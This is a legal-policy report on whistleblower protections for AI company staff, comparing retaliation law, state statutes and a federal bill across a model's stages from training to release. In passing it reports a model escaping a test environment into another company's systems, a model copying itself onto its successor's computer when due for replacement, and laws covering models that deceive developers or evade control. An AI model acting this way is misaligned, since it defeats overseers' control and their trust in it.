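# Whistleblower protection for employees of AI developers, from model development to harms after release

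## What does whistleblower protection do, and why does the stage of a model matter?

Whistleblower protection forbids employers to punish people for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. In the AI industry, it matters mostly to engineers, researchers and policy staff at companies that build large models, and to outside evaluators, the people and organisations that test a developer's models without being its employees. These people often see a risk before regulators or customers can. Whether the law protects them when they report it depends on who they are, what they report and whom they tell. It can also depend on the model's stage between training and public use.

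Private employment in the United States is normally "at-will", which the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) defines as a relationship that the employer can end at any time, for any reason except an illegal one, or for no reason. Every state except Montana presumes at-will employment, while most other countries require cause for dismissal. An American engineer who is fired for repeatedly raising objections in safety meetings therefore usually has no legal claim.

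Whistleblower law is an exception to that rule. The federal government's *Termination guidance for employers* (2025) lists retaliation for reporting illegal or unsafe practices as an illegal reason for dismissal, alongside discrimination by race, sex or age. But Sayidali, Ganz and Koch point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law, and that protections for private-sector workers mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing. Congress tended to write these protections after a scandal, as it did for corporate fraud after Enron collapsed.

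State courts provide fallback protection through the public-policy exception, which makes a dismissal wrongful if it violates an explicit and well-established policy of the state. The standard example is firing someone for claiming compensation after an injury at work (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2001). Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student who has compared American AI laws and bills, thinks an employee dismissed for disclosing a serious AI risk might win on this ground. But the chance of winning in court later is little comfort to someone deciding whether to speak, and Gantt argues that the law has to assure employees beforehand that they will keep their jobs.

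### The anatomy of a retaliation claim

Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm an employer inflicts on someone because of a protected disclosure. A protected disclosure is a report that meets the law's conditions on what is reported, what the person reporting it believes, and who receives it. The US Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates complaints under 25 federal statutes. According to OSHA's *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025), all 25 share four elements: protected activity, the employer's knowledge of it, an adverse action, and a link between the activity and the action.

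Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) describes a case that illustrates the elements. Trevor Murray was a research strategist at the Swiss bank UBS who wrote reports on mortgage-backed securities. Federal rules required Murray to certify that the reports were independent. Two leaders of the bank's trading desk pressed for more favourable reports, and Murray told a supervisor. The supervisor, who had recently given Murray a strong review, advised Murray to write what the business wanted and later recommended removing Murray from the post. UBS then fired Murray.

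**The report must be of a kind the law lists.** Murray sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of publicly traded companies who report criminal fraud or violations of securities law. A report of pressure to skew research for investors could qualify. A complaint that the trading desk was taking foolish risks with the bank's own money probably would not have qualified, even if it was correct.

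Murray did not have to prove that the traders had broken the law. OSHA's manual for investigators generally requires only a reasonable belief, held in good faith, so a reporter who turns out to be wrong can still be protected. An exception applies to truck drivers who refuse to drive because the trip would break a safety rule, in which case the trip must actually have been a violation. Several AI laws use the phrase "reasonable cause to believe" for much the same standard.

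To be protected, an employee must report to a recipient the law permits. Murray went to a supervisor, which was enough. Most of the federal statutes also cover reports to a government agency. Protection for talking to journalists is less certain, though OSHA, in its manual, counts some media statements about unsafe workplaces as protected.

A retaliation claim requires that the employer punished the employee and that someone involved in the decision knew of the report, or at least suspected it. Dismissal is the most obvious punishment, but OSHA counts anything that could dissuade a reasonable employee from reporting, including blacklisting, a duller assignment or a threat. Investigators can infer the knowledge or suspicion from the circumstances. For example, if a complaint concerns the only lathe in a plant, and one person operates it, the employer can guess who complained. The same reasoning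 would apply to an anonymous report about a model test that three people ran.

Whistleblower claims often depend on the causal link between the complaint and the firing, because employers seldom write down that they fired someone for complaining. Investigators therefore look at timing, hostile remarks, how the company treated other people who did the same thing, and whether its explanation has changed.

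Statutes differ in how strong the link between the report and the employer's action must be. The main federal workplace-safety law has the strictest test, which requires that the employer would not have acted "but for" the report. A group of environmental statutes requires the report to have been a substantial, "motivating" factor. Sarbanes-Oxley and many later laws are the least strict and require only that the report was a *contributing factor*, not necessarily the main one.

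Once the employee has shown that much, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action against an otherwise identical employee who never made a report. OSHA's manual describes this as "highly probable or reasonably certain", a much stricter standard than the "more likely than not" of an ordinary civil case. For example, a company that dismisses a tester for missed deadlines would want records showing that it dismisses other people for missing deadlines too.

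UBS argued that Murray also had to prove retaliatory intent, something like personal animosity. In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Treating someone worse because of a report is enough, even if the employer acts without malice.

Murray later lost when the case went back to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in Manhattan. UBS challenged the trial judge's instruction that a contributing factor is anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision, and the court agreed that this was too loose, Claims Journal (2025) reported. The employee's report must "actually cause or help cause" the dismissal. UBS therefore did not have to pay the $903,300 verdict or $1.77 million in legal bills, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case again on 24 November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*. OSHA's manual still gives the looser definition,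 which comes from a 1993 ruling by a different appeals court, so even the contributing-factor test, the most favorable to whistleblowers, can mean different things in different places.

A dismissal at OpenAI shows why the burden of proof matters to AI staff. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. An outsider cannot tell who is right. Under a contributing-factor statute, the timing would support her case, and the company would need strong evidence for its own account. But the statute would apply only if her original objection was a protected disclosure.

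### Material scope and personal scope

That threshold has two parts, and much of the argument over AI whistleblowing concerns one or the other. *Material scope* is what people may report under a law's protection, and *personal scope* is whom the law protects. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the main federal bill, uses the same two headings.

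A law can be broad in whom it protects but narrow in which reports it covers, or the reverse. If a statute protects reports of any serious danger, but only when they come from employees, a contractor who finds such a danger has no protection. If it covers everyone who has ever worked on the model, but only for reports of crimes, a researcher with good evidence of a hazard that no law forbids is also unprotected.

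In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) treat both personal scope (who is protected) and material scope (what they can report) as open design choices. They note that most existing protections cover all employees of an organisation, and that the central question for AI is whether to add contractors and other third parties. Including them would improve accountability, but developers might have to build extra reporting channels and legal arrangements. They also find that many existing whistleblower laws across sectors centre on reports of legal violations.

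### The stages of a model's life

Timing matters to both kinds of scope, though neither explicitly mentions it, because different people know different things at different points, and because a danger can exist long before anything unlawful or harmful happens. The stages below are a simplification. Developers retrain and update models after release, so one model may be in several stages at once.

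In **training**, a developer feeds a model huge amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The people who gather the data, run the computing clusters and secure the trained model know the most at this stage. They may know that the data includes copyrighted work or images of child abuse, or that the weights would be easy to steal. Outsiders know little, and Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which major developers scored an average of 32% for openness about data sources.

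**Testing before release** shows what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold up. In-house testers, and sometimes outside evaluators, see the results first. Gitau and colleagues list what an evaluator might notice: a developer that reports only its better results, a test whose design understates the model's abilities, or a misleading account to a regulator. Many outside evaluators work under a partnership between their organisation and the developer, so they are neither the developer's employees nor its contractors. Whistleblower protection limited to those two groups would not cover them at this stage.

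Testing itself can also cause harm. In 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen this coming and warned a government body.

**Internal use** means running a model inside the company that made it, before or without releasing it. Staff may use it to write code or help research its successor. At this stage, insiders are almost the only people who know how the model behaves, because customers and journalists don't have access to it. Bommasani and colleagues observe that rules for internal activity are common in other high-risk fields. Biosecurity rules, for instance, apply inside the laboratory whether or not anything leaves it.

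**Release**, or deployment, makes the model available to people outside the company. More insiders now have relevant information, including product managers, lawyers and executives, who see both the test results and the launch date. At this stage, an insider can often report a decision, such as going ahead despite a warning or skipping a step in the company's own safety policy.

**Monitoring after release** reverses much of the earlier imbalance between insiders and outsiders. According to Bommasani and colleagues, citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to identify technological harms. But each user sees only their own conversations, while the company or the firm hosting the model can examine many users' conversations. Staff who handle complaints may therefore notice a pattern while outsiders still have only scattered anecdotes. The 2024 index found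 that developers were least open about their models' effects in the world, with an average score of 15%. Gantt's example of what an employee might disclose at this stage is that some models foster emotional attachment in users and contribute to psychotic episodes.

So insiders tend to know the most that others don't early on, when the harm is only predicted. Once the harm is obvious, other people can often see it too.

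### The 2024 origin of the debate

The current debate began with a dispute at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Daniel Kokotajlo joined the company as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned two years later. When he left, he refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. This put his vested equity, which he had already earned, at stake. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) puts its value at about $2 million, while Gantt gives about $1.7 million.

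The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on 17 May 2024 that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed (quoted by Simon Willison). Anyone who declined to sign could lose all their vested equity. Within a week, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so. It released most of them from the non-disparagement clauses, except where the clauses bound both sides, and said it would drop the language from future exit papers. In its memo, which NBC Los Angeles carried in a CNBC report, the company apologised for not changing the terms sooner.

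Kokotajlo's case does not fit the structure of a retaliation claim very well, because nobody had dismissed him and the pressure came from a contract. But the case showed how a company could keep former employees quiet without firing anyone, and confidentiality agreements have been part of the debate ever since.

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders and ten other current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

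The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments. The first was not to use agreements to stop criticism about risks, or take away vested benefits because of it. The second was to set up a verifiably anonymous way for employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. The third was to support a culture of open criticism, as long as trade secrets are protected. The fourth was not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed, though the signatories accepted that employees should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed. OpenAI responded in a statement to the New York Times, reprinted by TIME, that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial".

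The letter addressed all four demands to companies, but its most lasting complaint was about the law. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Bommasani and colleagues later gave the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may create a clear risk without breaking any existing law. Under a statute that protects only reports of illegality, an employee who reports such a release fails at the first step of the claim, however strong the evidence.

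The US federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even where nobody has broken a rule. But as Sayidali and colleagues note, the Act covers only government employees, and most state laws still protect only reports of legal violations. California has since extended protection to some warnings of catastrophic risk from AI.

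People who want broader protection disagree about which stages of a model's development and use it should cover. Some would protect warnings from training onward, because insiders may be the only people who know about a problem at that stage. Others worry that early warnings rest on forecasts and can expose trade secrets before anyone has been harmed. There is also disagreement about whether a special AI law should cover harms after release that are serious for the people affected but far short of catastrophic.

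## What do US state laws protect at each stage?

California, Connecticut and Illinois have each passed a law that protects some AI employees who warn of catastrophic risk, and all three laws apply as early as training. New York regulates the same kind of company but relies on general employment law to protect whistleblowers. The lack of a specific protection matters less there because New York's general law already protects reports of serious dangers that break no rule, as does Illinois's. The general laws of California and Connecticut protect only reports of violations.

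California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the whistleblower part of Connecticut's SB 5 took effect in October 2026. Illinois's SB 315 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act take effect in January 2027.

### From the first training run to release

SB 53 protects warnings about catastrophic risk. *Labor Code section 1107*, as published by Public.Law, defines this as a real and foreseeable chance that a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will contribute substantially to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

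Those four nouns cover a model's whole life. Development means training and testing the model. Storage means keeping its weights on a server, and it matters at every stage because someone could steal them. Use means running the model inside the company, and deployment means releasing it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (SB 5, 2026) contain the same four nouns.

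The employer must also be a frontier developer, but a company can become one long before it has a finished model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, the bill defines a frontier developer as anyone who has started training a model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 computing operations on it. Connecticut's law applies even earlier, when a company "intends to train" such a model.

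Illinois's wording is more open to dispute. SB 315 covers a company that "initiates the training of" a frontier model, but it defines a frontier model as one that *was trained* with more than 10^26 operations. It has no phrase about intentions. A company halfway through its first large training run could therefore argue that it has no frontier model yet. A court would probably resist that reading, because it would leave the word "initiates" without effect.

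In Connecticut, Illinois and New York, the count of operations includes those used after the original training run for fine-tuning (training an existing model further for particular purposes) or any other material modification. A developer that keeps retraining a released model could therefore cross the threshold months after launch.

### What the definitions leave out

The laws cover every stage but only a few kinds of danger. In California and Illinois, they cover dangers in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

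Connecticut's law doesn't cover a model evading control unless the danger also involves one of those weapons, or an unsupervised cyberattack or crime. Its definition of a cyberattack is also narrow. The intruder must both get in without permission and impair data or systems, so copying a database without damaging it would have to count as theft to be covered.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the research organisation Institute for Law & AI, describes large gaps in the California list. The definition excludes the risk that a model carries out a cyberattack or a murder at a person's direction, however large that risk is. It also excludes hundreds of deaths that one model causes separately and at different times, because they do not arise from a single incident. The institute also objects to the 50-person threshold.

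A risk does not count if it comes from information that anyone could find in much the same form outside an AI model, or from the federal government's lawful activity. Harm from a model combined with other software does not count if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in share value is not property damage under any of these laws.

The other important definition, that of a critical safety incident, determines which employees count as covered employees. In California, Illinois and New York, it also determines which events the developer must report to the state, and failing to report one is a violation that employees can then disclose. Connecticut's law does not use the term, but its definition of a covered employee contains a similar list. All the lists have four kinds of event: theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and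 a model's deception of its own developer.

The state laws differ on property damage. If someone steals a model's weights and causes financial loss but no injury, the theft is a listed incident under California's Labor Code and Connecticut's law, but not under Illinois's. California uses the Labor Code list to decide which employees are covered, and a separate list to decide what a developer must report. The reporting list counts only death or bodily injury, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A security engineer could therefore be covered because of the risk of a theft that the company would not have to report if it caused only financial loss.

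In all these states, loss of control counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. When an OpenAI model got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, the break-in was therefore not a loss-of-control incident unless it physically hurt someone. It might still qualify as deception if the model deceived OpenAI to get around its controls.

Of the four, only deception counts before anyone is harmed. It must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Connecticut's wording also seems to require the deception to succeed, because it covers techniques that subvert the developer's control, while California and Illinois cover techniques a model uses "to subvert" it.

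The exclusion for designed tests affects much of what safety researchers do. The California committee's analysis describes an experiment in which a model due for replacement put its own code on the computer meant for its successor. If researchers built the test to provoke that sort of behaviour, the result is not an incident, and the developer need not report it. A reasonable argument for the exclusion is that, without it, the developers that looked hardest for deception would have to file the most reports.

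But the exclusion applies only to the definition of an incident, not to the definition of catastrophic risk. A covered employee in California who thinks such a test reveals a real danger of a model evading control can still report the danger if it is large enough. This would be harder in Connecticut, because evading control is not on the list.

California's legislators added some of these limits late, to meet opponents' concerns. They narrowed some kinds of incident to events that actually result in harm, and merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of catastrophic risk. They also excluded models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They removed independent audits from the bill and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Several of these changes reduced what developers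 must do, and therefore how many violations an employee could report.

### Dangers and violations

California's SB 53 protects covered employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself (section 1107.1, FindLaw). They can report such a danger even if the developer has broken no law. In both cases, they need reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists.

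Everyone else at the company depends on an older statute, Labor Code section 1102.5. It protects employees in every industry, but only when they have reasonable cause to believe they are disclosing a violation of the law. Before SB 53, a report that a model had a dangerous ability would usually not have qualified for protection. Such a report still does not qualify if the employee is outside the group SB 53 covers and the developer has met all its legal duties.

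SB 53 does help those other employees indirectly, because it creates new duties that developers can violate. For instance, section 1102.5 now covers an employee who reports that a company made a misleading statement about its safety framework. The Institute for Law & AI counts this indirect help among the law's main successes.

These duties vary by stage. A frontier developer must never make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer must also follow its published framework, which has to describe how it secures unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use. It must send the state a summary of any assessment of those internal risks, normally every three months. At release, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, but only a large one has to include its risk assessments. After a critical safety incident, a developer must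 tell the state within 15 days, or a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

An employee outside the covered group has more violations to report as a model gets closer to release. Before release, a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has very few rules to break other than the ban on misleading statements. The covered employee's right to report a danger matters most at these early stages, when a danger may exist without any violation.

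In Illinois the difference between the tiers is much smaller. SB 315 gives covered employees the same two grounds as California's law, but the state's general Whistleblower Act already protects any employee who reports a violation or a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". *Public Act 103-0867* added the protection for reporting dangers in January 2025 and replaced "reasonable cause to believe" with a "good faith belief". Good faith should be easier to show, since it depends more on the employee's honesty than on the evidence.

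It is not entirely clear whether the Illinois Whistleblower Act covers future dangers. It protects reports about an "activity, policy, or practice" that *poses* a danger. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB2925* (2025), a bill by Representative Bob Morgan, proposed adding "past, current, or future" before "activity". Morgan may have wanted only to clarify the existing meaning, but an employer could argue that the unamended wording does not cover a model it has yet to release. The employee could reply that training the model is a current activity, whenever the harm might occur.

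New York's frontier AI law has no specific protections for whistleblowers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has ten sections, on matters such as transparency, incident reports and penalties, but none on retaliation. Earlier drafts included whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final text leaves employees' existing rights intact.

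New York gives whistleblowers fairly strong rights. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, in the text on FindLaw, protects an employee who reasonably believes that an employer's practice violates the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also covers former employees and many independent contractors. It doesn't require the danger to be catastrophic or the employer to be an AI company of a particular size. Once the RAISE Act is in force, any employee will also be able to report a violation of it as a violation of law.

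Before a 2021 amendment, judges routinely dismissed claims under New York's Section 740 when the violation did not create a specific danger to public health, as a 2025 decision published by the New York State Courts explains. An employee who had reported tax evasion could lose for that reason. The amendment extended protection to reports of any kind of violation and kept it for reports of dangers. By contrast, California's general law started by protecting reports of violations, and SB 53 added protection for reports of dangers only for one group of employees at one group of companies.

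Connecticut's general law resembles California's. The version in Justia's *2023 Connecticut General Statutes* (2023) protects an employee who reports an actual or suspected violation of a law or regulation. The whistleblower section of SB 5 adds protection for covered employees who report catastrophic dangers. But that section doesn't require anyone to publish a safety framework or report incidents, so unlike SB 53, it creates few new violations for employees who aren't covered to report.

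### Who can sue

A right to report does little to protect employees unless someone can enforce it. The table shows what happens when an employer retaliates against an employee for reporting a danger that involves no legal violation.

| State | Who can sue | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|
| California | The covered employee, under SB 53 | Damages, attorney's fees and an early injunction |
| Connecticut | The attorney general, under SB 5 | Up to $1,000 per violation, payable to the state, and an injunction |
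| Illinois | The employee or the attorney general, under the Whistleblower Act | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, up to $10,000 in fixed damages, a $10,000 penalty payable to the employee, and legal costs |
| New York | The employee, under section 740, within two years | Reinstatement or future pay in its place, lost wages, attorney's fees, a penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful |

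SB 53 uses the contributing-factor test that applied in Trevor Murray's case against UBS, and puts the same heavy burden of proof on the employer. The Illinois Whistleblower Act gives the employer a defence only if it acted "solely" for other reasons, which should also favour employees. New York's defence doesn't include the word "solely", so an employer that had several reasons for a dismissal may find it easier to win there.

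California's rules on injunctions could be especially useful to someone who reports early. A covered employee can ask a court for a temporary order while the case is undecided, and needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. A tester who has objected to a planned release may benefit more from an order before the release than from damages two years later.

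In California, the Labor Commissioner can impose a fine of up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules, while other violations of SB 53 can cost a large developer $1 million. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that $10,000 will deter a company with revenue above $500 million, but thinks a lawsuit by the employee might.

SB 315 forbids retaliation but sets no penalty for it and gives individuals no right to sue. An Illinois employee has to seek a remedy under the Whistleblower Act, which covers the same reports and more. In practice, SB 315 mainly adds duties for the company, such as telling covered employees about their rights and, at large developers, running an anonymous internal process for reports.

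Connecticut's law is the weakest because of both its $1,000 limit and its wording. Read literally, SB 5 bans any "rule, regulation, policy or contract" that allows retaliation, but not retaliation itself. If a manager dismissed a tester without relying on any written rule, the attorney general would have to argue that the company was enforcing an unwritten policy.

An employee in Connecticut who reported a violation can sue under the general law. But USLegal notes that the employee must first exhaust any administrative remedies and has only 90 days to go to court. FindLaw's *Protection of employee who discloses employer's illegal activities or unethical practices* adds that the law limits what the employee can recover, though the court may also award costs and attorney's fees. Neither statute provides an individual claim for someone who reported a danger that broke no law.

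No official figures exist yet on how often employees use these protections. From January 2027, California's attorney general must give the legislature and governor an anonymised yearly summary of reports from covered employees.

### Which companies the laws cover

On 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only two companies publicly known to meet the 10^26 threshold for frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was a large frontier developer. New York's definition excludes companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

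Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was the obvious absence. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on how the company trains its models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is about how developers might limit the pace of progress, not about whistleblowers. But it says that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, which bears directly on these laws. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported this prominently.

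Many of those models used considerably less, according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The total includes reinforcement learning, the later phase of training in which a model learns from rewards. So Anthropic cannot have crossed the threshold with these models through something Kaplan left out.

The laws could still cover Anthropic, because a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. Kaplan wrote about most models, not all, and a commenter on the same post thought the company's largest models might well have used more.

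Protection for reports about a developer's smaller models differs by state. California's Labor Code covers catastrophic risks from any "foundation model", a broad term for general-purpose models that has no compute threshold. If Anthropic has trained one model above the threshold, its covered employees in California can also report catastrophic dangers from its smaller models. SB 315 covers only risks from a frontier model, so an Illinois employee worried about a smaller Claude model would have to rely on the Whistleblower Act. Connecticut's definition of catastrophic risk also refers to a "frontier model", but the section doesn't define the term.

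If no Anthropic model had crossed the threshold, the gap would be much larger, because Anthropic's safety staff in California would have no special protection and could safely report only violations of law. Employees may not know whether their employer's models have crossed the threshold, since developers seldom publish how much computing they use. Illinois and New York must publish lists of the large frontier developers registered with them, which will help a little, but smaller frontier developers will not be on those lists.

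California's legislators knew that the threshold might become outdated. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that as training becomes more efficient, it may take less computing to produce a model capable of catastrophic harm. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in 2024, he warned that smaller models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a developer. The final version only has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes each year from 2027, which take effect only if the legislature acts on them.

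Kaplan's statement suggests that some models below the threshold have already helped advance the frontier. The general laws of Illinois and New York avoid this problem because they protect employees whether or not the employer has trained a large model.

### One finding at four stages

Suppose that in February 2027, when all the laws are in force, an in-house safety tester finds that a model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon. The tester emails a manager, gets no answer, writes to the state's attorney general and then loses their job. The employer is a large frontier developer, its finished model will exceed the compute threshold, and assessing this kind of danger is the tester's job, so the tester is a covered employee.

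Some problems are the same at every stage. To use SB 53, the tester needs reasonable cause to believe that the model's help could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The tester should also be able to show that the model offers more than textbooks or a search engine, because SB 53 has an exclusion for public information. The general laws in Illinois and New York have neither requirement. In Connecticut, the warning fits the definition of catastrophic risk at every stage. However, the tester cannot sue under SB 5 and has to rely on the attorney general to act.

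**During training**, the company can fairly reply that the model is unfinished, nobody outside can use it, and there is time to fix the fault. The tester in California must have reasonable grounds for thinking that the company's activities already pose a specific and substantial danger. Evidence that the weights are easy to steal would help the tester, since the law covers storage as well as release. In Illinois, the company might also argue that a half-trained model is not yet a frontier model. A claim under the Whistleblower Act avoids that argument, but the company could still argue that the danger lies in the future.

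New York's law protects the email to the manager straight away. Writing to the attorney general is riskier because Section 740 normally requires an employee to first make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. An employee can skip this if the danger is imminent and serious, or if the employee reasonably believes the supervisor already knows and will do nothing. Few dangers are imminent during training, so the tester would probably have to rely on the manager's silence to justify writing to the attorney general.

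**In testing before release**, the danger becomes more specific because the company has a launch date and the tester can see which safeguards it plans to use. A finding that the model helps with weapons is not excluded for coming from a test designed to produce it, because the exclusion for such tests concerns deception.

The company may also violate the law at this point. If its published framework promises extra safeguards for any model with this ability and managers decide to skip them, that would violate SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so the tester's colleagues in California and New York could report it too. In Illinois, the duty to follow a framework does not begin until January 2028. A plan to leave the finding out of the transparency report is a harder case in every state, because the company does not have to publish that report until release, and an employee who reports the plan before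 then is reporting a violation that has not happened yet.

**If the company is using the model internally**, it may say that only vetted staff have access. The tester's claim about danger then depends on how many people have access, what safeguards exist, and how well the company protects the weights. But California, Illinois and New York all require large developers to send state authorities summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If the company assessed this risk and left out the tester's result, the tester could report a misleading summary as well as a danger. These summaries are confidential, so an outsider could not notice the omission.

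**After release**, the tester has the strongest case. Anyone with access to the model can now ask it for help, so a New York employee could more easily argue that the danger is imminent and go directly to the attorney general. A transparency report that left out or misdescribed the finding violates the law in California, Illinois and New York. The model's ability becomes a critical safety incident only when someone is harmed. The developer must then report it within 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois and New York.

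The result changes more if a different employee makes the report. Suppose an engineer who maintains the company's servers and has no safety responsibilities reads the test results and writes the same letter. In Illinois and New York, the engineer has nearly the same protection as the tester at every stage. In California, the engineer is protected only if the letter discloses a violation. Before release, if the company has followed its framework and made no false statements, there may be no violation to disclose. In that case, SB 53 would not protect the engineer even for raising the danger with the tester.

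## What would the proposed federal laws add?

No federal law yet specifically protects whistleblowers at private AI companies. The main proposal, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect people who report AI dangers or violations of federal law at any stage. It sets no minimum company size or number of deaths. Its main weakness is that it protects reports of a danger that breaks no law only if the company has failed to respond to the danger appropriately. A discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would also protect whistleblowers but would block some state AI laws for three years.

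Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the whistleblower bill in May 2025 with five cosponsors from both parties. The Senate sent it to its health and labour committee the same day. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a tracking page updated in June 2026, lists no later action. The bill has a companion in the House, H.R.3460.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the full House had passed its version by mid-October, but only a committee had approved the Senate's. The final text, the U.S. House of Representatives'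 *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December 2026. The bill was still awaiting passage on that date, so the amendment was not yet law even if the final text included it.

The whistleblower bill is competing with other AI bills for attention. Members had introduced dozens across both chambers by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a cosponsor of the whistleblower bill, and Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing leaders that month for a vote on an AI bill of their own.

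### What the Senate bill would protect

The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is any lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire "emerging" AI technology by theft or other means, even if nothing has been stolen and the lapse breaks no law. "Emerging" means the system performs at or above the state of the art at the time of the lapse. An engineer who reports that the newest model's weights are poorly protected would qualify, but the same report about a model from three years ago probably would not.

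An AI violation can be a breach of federal law "related to or committed during the development, deployment, or use" of AI. It can also be a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that those activities may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The words "may pose" should cover a danger from an unreleased model. Whether Illinois's Whistleblower Act covers such a danger is open to dispute.

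The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. The server engineer whom SB 53 leaves out would have the same rights as a safety tester. The bill defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays a person for work, so it would apply whether or not a developer's models had crossed the 10^26 threshold. It would also cover a hospital or bank that uses AI. The bill excludes common products with embedded AI, such as word processors and map navigation. It also leaves out most outside evaluators, because the developer does not pay them.

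The bill would protect employees who report to a supervisor, or to a colleague they reasonably believe can investigate or fix the problem. It would also protect reports to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the US attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. It would not protect statements to journalists or the public.

### Remedies and contracts

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The contributing-factor test would apply. A successful employee would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The change would be greatest in Connecticut, where someone who reports a danger that breaks no law cannot sue.

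Gitau and colleagues read the bill as allowing a lawsuit within six years of the retaliation or three years of learning the key facts, whichever is later, up to ten years. But the initial complaint would follow the procedure of the federal aviation whistleblower law, which normally gives people only 90 days to file. An employee who relied on the six-year limit could miss that first deadline and lose the claim.

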